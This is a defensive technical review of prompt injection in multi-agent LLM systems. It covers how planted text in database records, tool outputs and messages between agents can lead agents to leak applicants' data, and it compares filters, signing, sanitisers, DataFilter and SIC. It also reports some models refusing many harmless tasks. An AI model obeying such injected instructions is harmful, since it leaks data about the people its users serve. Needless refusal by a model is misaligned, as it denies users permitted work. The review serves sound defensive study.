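# Defending multi-agent LLM systems against prompt injection: methods, engineering cost, evidence and privacy

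## Multi-agent systems, prompt injection and how defences are measured

A multi-agent LLM system uses several large language models (LLMs) that divide a task and pass results to one another. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into text that a model will read, and the model follows them as though its user had given them. In a multi-agent system, an instruction that one model picks up from a web page can steer another model that never read the page. Developers defend against this with filters on incoming text, program code that blocks certain actions, and designs that keep outside text away from the model that makes the plan. Each of these defences takes time or money, or stops some ordinary tasks from working.

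### Agents, tools and orchestrators

An agent is a language model that can call tools to carry out a task. The model only produces text, so to act, it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and the values to pass to it (for an email tool, the recipient and the body). Ordinary software around the model then runs the tool. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The agent receives a system prompt from the developer and a request from the user. It may fetch background documents and reason about the next step. The model then writes a tool call, the software executes it, and the result goes into the context, the running text from which the model produces its next output. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer.

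An orchestrator is the agent or program that splits a user's task, assigns the parts to sub-agents and combines their results. A sub-agent is an agent that receives its task from another agent instead of from the user. The orchestrator often reaches its sub-agents through tool calls, sending a message and getting text back as it would from a search engine. The sub-agent treats the orchestrator as its user, which is important for security.

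Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working example. A lead agent analyses a question and starts three to five sub-agents, which search in parallel, each with its own context, and report back. With Anthropic's mid-2025 models, this arrangement outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test of research questions. Developers accept the extra exposure to prompt injection because of gains of this size.

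### Why a model confuses instructions with data

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a database developer can write a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance and leaves a slot for the user's input. The database engine treats anything in that slot as a value and never runs it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that an LLM predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that computation marks one passage as a command and another as data.

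Developers add markers to the context to show where the system prompt ends and retrieved data begins. But Wang and colleagues point out that the model still processes the whole context as one sequence, so untrusted text can imitate trusted text. Training can teach a model to give less weight to instructions in the wrong part of the context, which makes an attack less likely to work but still possible. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind that parameterised queries provide for databases. He bases this conclusion on how the models work and hedges it, and it doesn't rule out models that resist most attacks in practice.

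Prompt injection comes in two forms. In direct injection, the person using the system types the hostile instruction, usually to override what the developer wrote. In indirect injection, an attacker with no direct contact with the system hides the instruction in content that an agent will later read. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces research on the direct form to 2022 and credits Greshake and colleagues with introducing the indirect form in 2023.

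Indirect injection is the main concern for agents because anyone who can post a hotel review or send an email can put text in front of one. The user whose request leads the agent to read that text is unaware of the attack. Ma and colleagues therefore place the trust boundary between the agent and the data it reads. A trust boundary is a point where content passes from a less trusted source to a component that may act on it.

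### The job-applicant example

For an experiment in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a small system that illustrates most of what can go wrong. It has an orchestrator and two sub-agents. The database agent can query a company's database of job applicants. The notification agent can send emails and post messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A user asks the orchestrator to send a summary of all the applicants' details to a colleague, Julie, on Slack.

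One record in the database contains a planted instruction to send the applicants' data to an outside email address. If the notification agent complies, every applicant's personal details leave the company. Julie may still get the summary she requested, in which case the task looks to her as if it went normally. The attacker needs no password or database bug, and each agent uses only tools it is authorised to use. Peters-Gill and colleagues carried out this attack successfully with a strong defence running inside each of the three agents, then blocked it by keeping the record's text out of the instructions that agents give one another.

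### What several agents add to the risk

In a single-agent system, outside text arrives in the results of tool calls, so the defender knows where to put a filter. In a multi-agent system, the agents also exchange messages, which a filter on the system's outer edge does not inspect. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a post from the security company Trail of Bits, warns that malicious data in such a system can come from the environment, from users and from other agents, so an attacker can bypass a check on any one route. In the job-applicant example, a filter on web pages would miss the database record. A filter on database results would check the record but not the orchestrator's summary of it, in which the hostile request may be worded differently.

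Attackers can also reach an agent's tools through other agents. The database agent cannot send email, so an instruction that takes over only that agent cannot send anything out by email. The notification agent can send email but has no access to the database. Once the two exchange text through the orchestrator, an attacker who controls a single database record could use both the database access and the email tool.

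In computer security, this is called the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. The term goes back to a 1988 paper on operating systems by N. Hardy, cited in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), which studies the same failure in agent frameworks. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem formally. Let R be the set of allowed pairs of party and resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a resource for a user, and R contains (agent, resource) but not (user, resource). For example, an employee with no right to see the personnel database asks an agent to list everyone's salary, and the agent answers because it has access for administrative work.

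That definition does not quite fit the job-applicant example. The user there may be authorised to send emails about applicants. The person without authority is whoever wrote the planted record, and they are not a user of the system. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cover this case by treating prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy in which untrusted content uses the user's authority. They keep separate records of who delegated authority to whom and where each piece of content came from, and argue that a decision about a tool call needs both. For the outgoing email, the first record would show that the notification agent may send mail for this user, but only the second would show that the idea of sending this email came from a job applicant's file.

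David C extends the comparison by calling an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose request it is serving. An LLM that reads everything as one stream cannot reliably check this, so he advises limiting what the system around it can do.

Attackers can also exploit the trust between agents. According to *DelegateGuard* (2026), delegation hands over authority as well as data, and the receiving agent seldom has grounds to question either. One reason, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), is that developers generally do not train models to doubt the authority of whoever prompts them, and a sub-agent's prompt comes from another agent. An attacker who captures an agent with few privileges can use it to forge a message that a more privileged agent accepts as legitimate. *Trust propagation and structural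 containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes this pattern in chains of retrieval, analysis and execution agents. In systems where agents can create other agents, an agent that lacks a permission can also launch one that has it.

In an early demonstration, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested injected instructions that copied themselves from one agent's message to the next. The simulated chains began with an agent that read a document, email or web page, and the other agents refined its output. The attacks succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation than when all agents shared the full history. Instructions that did not copy themselves often failed to get past the second agent. In a simulated town of ten agents talking in random pairs, the infection reached every agent by about the fifth turn, but only when the attack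 also tampered with how the agents ranked their memories; otherwise it died out. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both long superseded, so the rates are out of date. The experiments still show that an agent with no direct contact with outside content can be compromised through other agents' messages.

### Four measures of a defence

Tests of defences rely mainly on four numbers. The small examples that follow use invented figures for the job-applicant system.

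**Attack success rate** is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. If testers plant 200 hostile records, one per run, and the applicants' data leaves the company in 30 of the runs, the rate is 15%. The rate depends on what counts as success. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark of simulated email, banking, travel and Slack tasks, uses a program to inspect the state of the simulated accounts after each run. It doesn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. *Render Before Reading* (2026) applies AgentDojo's strict rule, under which the attacker's goal must be complete with the right details, and runs a separate test in which any call to the attacker's chosen tool counts. If the notification agent emails the outside address but attaches the wrong file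 in 10 of the other 170 runs, the strict rate stays at 15% and the looser rate is 20%.

**Benign utility** is the share of ordinary tasks the system completes when there is no attack. If it completes 80 of 100 normal requests without a defence and 72 with one, the defence lowers benign utility by 8 percentage points. Debenedetti and colleagues also report utility under attack, which counts the runs where an injection is present and the agent finishes the user's task correctly, with no harmful side effects.

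A detector's **false positive rate** is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. A detector that flags 10 of 1,000 harmless applicant records has a rate of 1%. Even a rate this low can disrupt many tasks, because agents read many items per task. If the errors are independent and every alarm stops the task, false alarms would stop about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰) of tasks that read 20 harmless records.

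**Overhead** is the extra time or tokens that a defence uses (providers usually charge by the token). If a request takes 10 seconds and 5,000 tokens without a defence, and 14 seconds and 8,000 tokens with it, the overhead is 40% in time and 60% in tokens. Real figures can be much larger. Wang and colleagues found that an agent with Task Shield, a defence that checks each action against the user's goal, took 3.1 times as long to run as an undefended agent, which is an overhead of 210%. The same percentage overhead also adds more tokens in a system that already uses many. Anthropic found that its agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a defence that doubles token use would bring a multi-agent system to about 30 times as many as a chat.

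### Why attack success needs benign utility beside it

An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but nobody would deploy it because its benign utility is also zero. Published results regularly include less extreme versions of this agent.

Wang and colleagues tested Progent, a system that restricts which tool calls an agent may make, on tasks where the right action depends on what the agent finds along the way. Attacks that tried to switch the agent to a different tool succeeded less often against Progent than against any other defence tested. However, the agent completed fewer than 30% of ordinary tasks with Progent. It ran in 79% of the time it took undefended because it so often stopped early, so Progent would have looked like the best defence on security and speed alone. The test used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and tasks that fixed rules handle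 badly, so the low completion rate is weak evidence of how Progent would perform elsewhere. Ma and colleagues, using the same model on AgentDojo tasks, found that Progent kept its protection against attacks adapted to it.

Inaction can also come from the model itself. *Render Before Reading* reports trials in which no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under its default prompt. The records showed that the agent often put off financial actions when the user had not fully specified the details. The experimenters then told it in the system prompt that it had enough information to act, so that fewer attacks would fail merely because the agent did nothing. Peters-Gill and colleagues counted refusals by Claude Fable 5 on 52 of 97 harmless tasks. They suspect that the model associated the benchmark's setting with attacks, in which case real users would see fewer refusals.

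An attack fails whether the model refuses the injected instructions or is too weak to carry them out. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, since weak models often fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's. This pattern still partly holds. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues ran without any added defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had an attack success rate of 2.1%, against 36.1% for GPT-4.1. But Flash Lite completed only 27.8% of the benign tasks, while GPT-4.1 completed 78.4%. GPT-5.5 was an exception, since it completed 86.6% of the benign tasks and no attacks on it succeeded.

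That zero comes from 949 attempts with a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading it as general robustness, because large-scale testing with adaptive attacks has succeeded against every frontier model tried. The result is also subject to sampling error. When none of n attempts succeeds, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval they use is 3.84 / (n + 3.84). That is 0.4% for 949 attempts, and 16% for a developer who tries 20 attacks on a new system and sees none succeed.

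## Mapping where injected instructions enter and which defence covers each entry

Most defences sit at one point in a system and do nothing about text that arrives somewhere else. Before choosing any of them, a developer has to know which text an outsider can write and which tools that text might end up controlling. For a small system, the map fits on a page:

1. List every source of text that an agent reads, and who can change that text.
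2. List the agents, and note which of them reads each source.
3. List every path by which one agent's output reaches another, including shared memory and files.
4. List every tool with effects outside the system, and which agents can call it.
5. Mark a trust boundary wherever text from someone who may not use a tool reaches an agent that can use it, either directly or by instructing another agent.

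Teams that want a longer procedure can start from the *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) by OWASP, a software-security organisation. The guide applies OWASP's catalogue of agent threats to multi-agent systems.

### Filling in the lists

Injected instructions can enter through more than web pages and documents. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, also plants attacks in file names, configuration files, terminal output and archives. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) lists tool descriptions, tool outputs and messages between agents among the least monitored entry points. McHugh also records whether the injected text persists, since an instruction in an agent's memory or configuration file can take effect in a later session.

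Defenders need to establish who can change each field of a database. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) separates retrieval tools whose data the operator fully controls from those whose data outsiders can influence. A company's database of job applicants belongs in the second group, even though the company runs it, because the applicants supplied much of the data. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, planted instructions in a free-text field of a staff database's public table. They suggest that a junior employee could add such a record, or a customer could send in a complaint that the company's software files automatically. When a user with higher privileges asked an ordinary question, the database agent could read the planted text, fetch social security numbers from a private table and get the notification agent to email them out. Four of the five models they tested were vulnerable to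 at least one version of the attack. Access control on the private table didn't prevent the leak, because the agent that read the planted text was working for a user who was allowed to read that table.

For message paths, *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) writes each message as a sender, a receiver and a text, which is a convenient form for the third list. The layout of these paths affects security even when the model stays the same. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o harmful browser tasks. A single agent completed 10% of them. When an orchestrator divided the work among four specialists, the system completed 31%, because the specialists carried out small steps of a task that the single agent would have refused. When one executor replaced the specialists, the system completed 5%. The attacker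 in these tests was a malicious user, so the percentages don't transfer to planted content, but they are still a good reason to record roles, paths and shared memory on the map.

Some tools with outside effects don't look like ways of sending data. One of McHugh's examples is a chat window that loads images from outside addresses, since the image request can carry data. David C suggests judging how much each tool matters by imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to it.

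He also passes on a rule for the last step, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have its privileges reduced to that person's. A job applicant may not send email from the company's account, so an agent that has just read an applicant's record shouldn't be able to either. *AGATE* (2026) applies similar reasoning to permission, and does not accept tool descriptions, returned content or messages from other agents as grounds for authorising an action. Many boundaries can't be seen from inside any one agent. *SafeFlow* (2026) distinguishes unsafe paths that are visible in a single agent's context from those that appear only when the messages and tool calls of several agents are combined. The job-applicant attack follows the second kind of path.

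Here is the map for that system:

| Text | Who can change it | Agent that reads it | Outside effects within reach | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | The employee | Orchestrator | Email and Slack, through the notification agent | No |
| Applicant records | Applicants | Database agent | None directly | Yes, because the reply goes to the orchestrator |
| Database agent's reply | Applicants, in part | Orchestrator | Email and Slack, through the notification agent | Yes |
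| Orchestrator's instruction to the notification agent | The employee, and applicants through the summary | Notification agent | Email and Slack | Yes |
| Confirmations and errors from the email and Slack tools | The outside services | Notification agent | Email and Slack | Yes |
| Tool descriptions | The developer or the tool's supplier | Whichever agent has the tool | Whatever that agent can reach | Yes, if an outside supplier writes them |

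The attack by Peters-Gill and colleagues took effect at the fourth row. The orchestrator's program pasted the summary of the records into the sentence it sent to the notification agent, which treated the whole sentence as its user's request. The attack did not use the entry points in the last two rows, but a deployed version of the system would have them.

### Paul and Nandy's six-agent study

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested which defence works at which boundary in a system that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator assigns work to five other agents. The retrieval agent reads companies' filings with the US securities regulator, the code agent runs calculations, and the compliance agent checks results against the rules. The other two are an analysis agent and an output agent. The attacker controls some of the content that the agents process but none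 of the agents, and an attack succeeds if its target does something outside its permitted scope.

Paul and Nandy defined 14 attack vectors and built 50 payloads for each. Two researchers wrote the first versions and used templates to vary names and formatting. They revised each failed payload until it got past the warnings in the agents' system prompts. They ran every vector on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest of the three rates.

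| Category | Vectors and success rates | Category rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, through user input | Overriding instructions 22%; impersonating the system 18%; redefining the task 16% | 19% |
| Indirect, through tool outputs | Poisoned documents 48%; responses from outside services 44%; tool descriptions 42%; changes in output format 38% | 43% |
| Between agents, through messages | Poisoned responses 36%; imitation of system messages 34%; flooding the context 28%; manipulated delegation 26% | 31% |
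| Cascading, through the orchestrator | Misrouted tasks 32%; corrupted combination of results 28%; blocked termination 24% | 28% |

In a format change, a tool's output gains a new field that contains instructions, and the agent reads it without checking. An agent floods the receiver's context by sending so much text that the receiver's own system prompt drops out of it. In a cascading attack, one compromised agent causes the whole workflow to fail, for instance by getting the orchestrator to send sensitive work to the code agent, which has no compliance rules.

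They then added four defences, first separately and then together:

- Message signing attaches a cryptographic signature and a record of origin to each message between agents, and receivers set aside unsigned messages.
- Sanitisers, which check, strip or rewrite content before an agent reads it, stand at every agent's boundary.
- Scoped tools limit each agent to the tools its role needs, with enforcement outside the model.
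- Anomaly detection compares traffic between agents with the expected pattern.

The system-prompt warnings stayed in place throughout.

| Defence | Direct | Indirect | Between agents | Cascading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt warnings only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitisers | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Scoped tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
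| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Each defence is strong in one or two columns, mostly because of where it sits in the system. Signing covers only messages between agents, so it doesn't protect against a poisoned document or a hostile user. Sanitisers work well on tool outputs, which tend to have a known format in which stray instructions stand out. Scoped tools block the action an injected instruction calls for if that action is outside the agent's role, but they don't remove the instruction. Anomaly detection looks for unexpected recipients, volumes and sequences of messages, which a cascading attack produces when it changes which agent does what.

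The job-applicant attack would probably get past three of the four defences. The message to the notification agent comes from the orchestrator, so it would carry a valid signature. The notification agent is allowed to send email, so scoping tools by role would not stop it. Checking traffic between the agents would not help either, because only the final email is unusual. Only the sanitiser could stop the attack, unless the developer adds a rule about who may receive applicants' data.

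### Checking the figures

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting each category in their table by its number of vectors reproduces the first figure, (3 × 19 + 4 × 43 + 4 × 31 + 3 × 28) / 14 = 31.2. The same calculation for the bottom row gives (3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2, so the reported 4.2% is one percentage point too high. Perhaps they averaged only the direct and indirect rates, since the plain average of those two is 4.2 and they attribute the remaining successes to those categories, but the table shows successes in the other two as well.

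This error makes the defences look worse than the table does, so it doesn't favour the paper. Other problems are harder to explain. With 50 payloads per vector, a category has 150 or 200 attempts, and none of the four rates in the bottom row corresponds to a whole number of successes. For example, 3.8% of 150 is 5.7. Extra runs or a different way of averaging could account for this, but the paper describes neither. The orchestrator is a target in 8 vectors in the text but 9 in the table. According to the abstract, scoped tools eliminate privilege escalation entirely, but the table has no column for this result.

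Two of the defences also have puzzling results. The sanitisers check every message that enters or leaves an agent and limit its length specifically to prevent flooding, yet the rate for attacks between agents, including flooding, stays at 31%. Signing, on the other hand, seems to work better than it should. In response poisoning, the attacker's instructions arrive in the output of a compromised agent, which can sign its own messages. Paul and Nandy argue that injected instructions cannot forge a signature, which is true but only matters if the attacker needs to forge one. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* reports a test on 60 tasks in which the attacker held the signing key. Signed approvals alone stopped none of the unsafe actions, whereas a separate check of what the policy allowed stopped them all. The 91% reduction that Paul and Nandy credit to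 signing is therefore best read as protection against forged messages.

The 4.5% figure for anomaly detection also needs caution, because it seems to count every flagged attack as stopped. The detector runs alongside the workflow and can only read the messages, so something else has to stop an attack after the detector flags it.

The study's design limits how useful the percentages are to a developer today. Paul and Nandy refined the payloads against the baseline's system-prompt warnings, then reused them unchanged against the new defences, so the baseline faced a better-prepared attacker. They acknowledge this and cite a survey in which adaptive attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. Because they took the highest of three rates for each vector, a category's rate may not describe any one model. They also did not measure benign utility, so it is unknown how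 much the defences impair ordinary work.

All three models date from 2024. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw no attack succeed on GPT-5.5 even without added defences, so the 31.2% baseline is probably a poor guide to a system built on a current model. The gaps in coverage should last longer, because several follow from the design of the defence. For example, a signature check on messages between agents will miss a poisoned document whichever model reads it. The study is therefore much more useful for finding the entry points a planned defence leaves open than for predicting how many attacks will succeed.

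### How much a warning in the system prompt helps

The defence that takes the least work is a system prompt telling agents to reject unauthorised requests. All six of Paul and Nandy's agents had one, and four still acted outside their scope in at least one kind of attack. The study didn't test the agents without these instructions, so it can't show how much they helped.

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems* (Roshan and Nagesh, 2026), a Google study, made that comparison on a multi-agent coding assistant. The hardened prompts gave every sub-agent about 500 tokens of explicit security rules. In single-message attacks, the failure rate fell from 19.48% to 2.60%, which fits 30 and 4 failures in 154 scenarios. In longer conversations, it fell from 75.00% to 46.88%, or from 24 to 15 of 32 scenarios. With so few scenarios, the 95% interval around 46.88% runs from about 31% to 64%, and even 31% is a poor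 result for a system that can change code.

Attackers needed more effort and more turns against the hardened assistant. As direct requests stopped working, they disguised their requests as part of the assistant's normal job. Written rules are weak against this because the model has to recognise a harmful request before it can apply a rule. These attacks took place in chat, so they are only indirect evidence about instructions planted in documents.

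Nguyen and colleagues tested defences against planted instructions in single agents, using a set of cases chosen because attacks often succeeded. Hardened prompts reduced the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while separate classifiers built to catch unsafe chat left it at about 44%. Hardening also reduced ordinary performance more in some models than in others.

Specific rules in the prompt stop more attacks than a general warning, but they can also stop legitimate work. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, studied coding agents that receive hostile instructions in a third-party service's error messages. With a general security warning in the prompt, attacks still succeeded 94.7% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% on one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Explicit rules against particular operations cut these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then carried out only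 60.7% and 20.7% of legitimate requests, respectively. Error messages often call for a change to a file or permission, and a rule in the prompt gives the model no reliable way to tell who had the authority to ask for it.

Checks outside the prompt can be more selective. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tests agent failures in general, only some of which involve injection. In its tests, a guardrail that acted while the agent ran improved the scores of all six models by more than safety instructions did, and the gap was widest for the strongest models. The guardrail wrongly blocked 2 of the 429 scenarios that the agents had originally passed.

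Warnings protect even less against an attacker who can try repeatedly, and anyone who can submit one job application can usually submit ten. If a warning cut the success rate of each attempt from 20% to 5% (invented figures), the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts would fall only from 89% to 40%. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) makes this calculation with measured rates and finds that a warning lowered the ten-attempt figure from 99.8% to 99.5%. The starting rate was unusually high because the model had 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than a developer would normally choose for an agent, but the same arithmetic applies to a stronger model.

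A few hundred tokens of rules add little overhead and are worth including if the agents can still do their ordinary work. But in the job-applicant system, they shouldn't be the notification agent's only protection, because one successful injection is enough to send every applicant's details outside the company.

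## Sanitising content before an agent reads it

In Paul and Nandy's tests, sanitisers were the most effective single defence against attacks through tool outputs. The hard part is deciding what to remove. A sanitiser that deletes every request will also delete legitimate ones, such as "please call me after five" in a job applicant's cover note.

How strict the checks should be depends on where the text came from, which agent will read it and what that agent can do. An agent that counts applications by month needs only the dates, so the developer can drop every other field. The orchestrator in the job-applicant example also needs the cover notes, and its summary goes to an agent that can send email. A cover note sent to the orchestrator therefore needs stricter checks than one sent to an agent that can only return a score.

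### One applicant's record

| Field | Check | What an attacker can still write |
|---|---|---|
| Application date | Parse it as a date and write it out again in a standard form | A false date |
| Position applied for | Match it against the list of open positions | The wrong position |
| Name | Limit the length and remove control characters | A short phrase |
| Email address | Check the format and limit the length | A short phrase before the @ sign, or someone else's address |
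| Cover note | Remove hidden text, limit the length, filter out instructions and mark the rest as untrusted | Any wording that gets through the filter |
| CV as a PDF | Extract the text, then treat it like the cover note | The same, plus hidden text that the extraction misses |

The first two rows use schema validation, in which ordinary code compares each value with a declared type. The code rejects anything in a date field that isn't a date, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack. A date within the past ten years has only about 3,650 possible values, so an attacker can't fit a sentence into the field. Names are harder to restrict, because a narrow pattern would reject real applicants' names that contain hyphens, apostrophes or letters from unfamiliar alphabets.

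The cover note has to stay free text. A developer could reduce it to a few typed fields, such as years of experience, but that would lose most of what the applicant wrote. A model would also have to read the note to fill in the fields, and the note could mislead that model.

Length limits stop an attacker from flooding an agent's context and limit how much text later checks must process. They offer little other protection, because an injected instruction can be a single sentence.

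Removing hidden text means deleting whatever a human reader would not see, such as white letters on a white page, comments in a web page's code or characters with no width. Text can be hidden in different places in each file format, so each format needs its own rules. Attackers also conceal instructions in other ways. Wang, Li and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on prompt injection attacks, 27 of which used concealment. Three hid the instruction in images and three in encodings. The other 21 blended it into its surroundings or used wording optimised by an algorithm, and a hidden-text remover would not delete either kind.

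### Classifiers and spotlighting

An instruction classifier is a model that labels text as safe or as a likely injection, so that the software around the agent can block text labelled as an injection. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, tested two classifiers while developing their own defence, including PromptGuard, a small model from Meta. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of simulated tool outputs that contain attacks, a plainly worded injection succeeded against GPT-4o in 34.4% of cases without a defence and 33.8% with PromptGuard. When the same injection opened with an emphatic order to ignore all previous instructions, PromptGuard cut its success rate from 38.6% to 0.1%. PromptGuard had apparently learned to recognise that kind of phrase, which an attacker can leave out.

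The other classifier, DataSentinel, uses a model that is deliberately vulnerable to injection. It instructs the model to repeat a code and treats failure as a sign that the text contains an injection. DataSentinel raised so many false alarms that benign utility on AgentDojo fell from 81.4% to 36.6%, and the two strongest attacks still succeeded more than a third of the time.

Some newer tools delete the suspicious part and let the agent continue. *CommandSans* (2025) uses a small classifier to label individual tokens and removes those that belong to an instruction. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) compares each sentence with the user's request and the surrounding sentences, then deletes those that depart from the task, along with closely related ones. Datta and colleagues report attack success near zero, but warn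 that trained filters often fail on kinds of data they weren't trained on.

Spotlighting leaves the text in place and marks it as untrusted. The simplest form, delimiting, puts a marker at each end of the passage. Datamarking inserts a special character between the words, and encoding converts the whole passage into a form the model has to decode. Nguyen and colleagues used a version of delimiting that labels each passage with its source, such as a file, and adds a reminder not to obey the passage.

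Delimiting takes almost no engineering effort, but it offers weak protection. In the AgentDojo tests by Wang, Chen and colleagues, it reduced the success rate of the two strongest attacks from about 42% to 31–32%, and benign utility fell by about 4 percentage points. They didn't test datamarking or encoding, which may work better.

### DataFilter

A second model can also rewrite untrusted text before the agent reads it. DataFilter, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, receives the user's instruction and the untrusted text, then rewrites the text without the injections. Its developers started from about 19,000 public examples, each an instruction with some data. They planted instructions from other examples at random positions in the data and trained the model to reproduce the original data. They also included every example unaltered, to teach the model to leave harmless text alone.

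DataFilter needs the user's instruction because some commands in the data are legitimate, such as those in an AgentDojo email that is a to-do list. When the developers trained a version without the user's instruction, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but the filter deleted harmless commands along with hostile ones.

Tool results often arrive as JSON, a text format made up of named fields. A model that rewrites a whole JSON result can break its syntax, so the code around DataFilter splits the result into fields, filters each name and value separately, and rebuilds the structure. A developer could filter the applicant's record this way after schema validation, and skip the fields that the schema has already made safe.

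Multi-agent systems add a difficulty that these tests didn't cover. DataFilter assumes a trusted instruction that is separate from the data. The database agent's reply to the orchestrator fits this assumption, because the trusted instruction is the employee's request, which is separate from the reply. But the orchestrator's message to the notification agent mixes instruction and data in one sentence, so the filter cannot identify which part to clean.

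### Soft Instruction Control

Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense*, describe a more suspicious design, which they call Soft Instruction Control (SIC). It handles each tool result in five steps:

1. Code appends a known, harmless command to the text.
2. A model replaces every instruction in the text, including the added one, with a placeholder.
3. If the added command has survived, the agent halts, because something in the text has interfered with the rewriting.
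4. A further model call asks whether any instruction remains, and the agent halts if the answer is yes. The developer can also have the model check the text in smaller chunks.
5. Code removes the placeholders and passes the text to the agent.

A hostile text might tell the rewriting model to change nothing, but the model would then probably leave the harmless added command in place too, which would reveal the attack.

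Walter and colleagues also tried having SIC delete instructions or rephrase them as statements, instead of replacing them with placeholders. All three methods stopped the fixed attack in this comparison. Agents completed the most tasks under attack with placeholders and the fewest with rephrasing. The checker still classified some rephrased requests as instructions, and others had lost detail that the agent needed.

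The results for both defences on AgentDojo, mostly with GPT-4o, are as follows:

| Measure | DataFilter | SIC |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, fixed attacks | 0.0% to 1.2% | 0% |
| Benign utility | 79.4% | 55.7% |
| Attack success, adaptive attack | 83%, against 100% undefended | 15%, against 75% undefended |

SIC probably reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by at least 24 percentage points or so. In the same comparison, the agent completed 55.7% of these tasks with SIC and 79.4% with PromptGuard. PromptGuard is a classifier, which is unlikely to help an agent finish harmless work, so the undefended agent probably completed at least as many tasks as it did with PromptGuard. Walter and colleagues call the loss of utility minor, but they base this on tests of banking, Slack and travel tasks. The 55.7% figure corresponds to 54 of the 97 tasks in the full AgentDojo set, which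 also includes email. Emails contain many legitimate requests, so they may account for much of the loss.

In the adaptive tests, a model repeatedly revised each injection using full details of the defence. SIC lowered attack success by 60 percentage points and DataFilter by only 17, although the two results are not directly comparable because the undefended rates differ. The injections that got past DataFilter were often presented as a necessary step in the user's task. Those that got past SIC were worded as workflow descriptions, official notices or reports of a fault that needed a workaround. They avoided direct commands, so a search for commands is unlikely to find them.

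SIC's tendency to halt is also a weakness in the job-applicant system. Walter and colleagues leave out attacks that only stop the agent, but an applicant who stopped the company from summarising any applications would do real damage. A developer could limit the damage by setting the suspicious record aside for a person to read and continuing with the rest.

### Following a marker through a two-agent system

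An agent that summarises outside text can sanitise it even if nobody designed it to. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, measured this by putting a unique code inside each injected instruction and recording how far the code travelled. In the main test, the first agent read a poisoned web page and wrote a summary to shared memory, and the second agent read the summary and sent a report. Wang logged whether the code appeared in a tool result (exposure), in the shared memory (storage), in what the second agent read (relay) and in an outgoing message (execution).

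The whole study comprised 950 runs on five models, of which 764 used text and 186 used documents or audio. In the main test, every model was exposed to the code in every run, but the later stages differed sharply:

| Model | Runs | Stored | Relayed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
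| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two Claude models left the code out of their summaries in all 40 runs, so the second agent never received it. Wang concludes that developers should put a resistant model wherever agents write to shared memory. This advice is easy to follow, but the evidence for it is weak. The 95% interval for 0 in 40 extends to almost 9%. The models also ran at a temperature of zero, which makes their output nearly repeatable, so repeated runs of one scenario may count as little more than one observation. All the scenarios used a single kind of task, and the injected instructions were undisguised. The test also tracked only the code, so a summary that dropped the code but kept the hostile request would have counted as clean.

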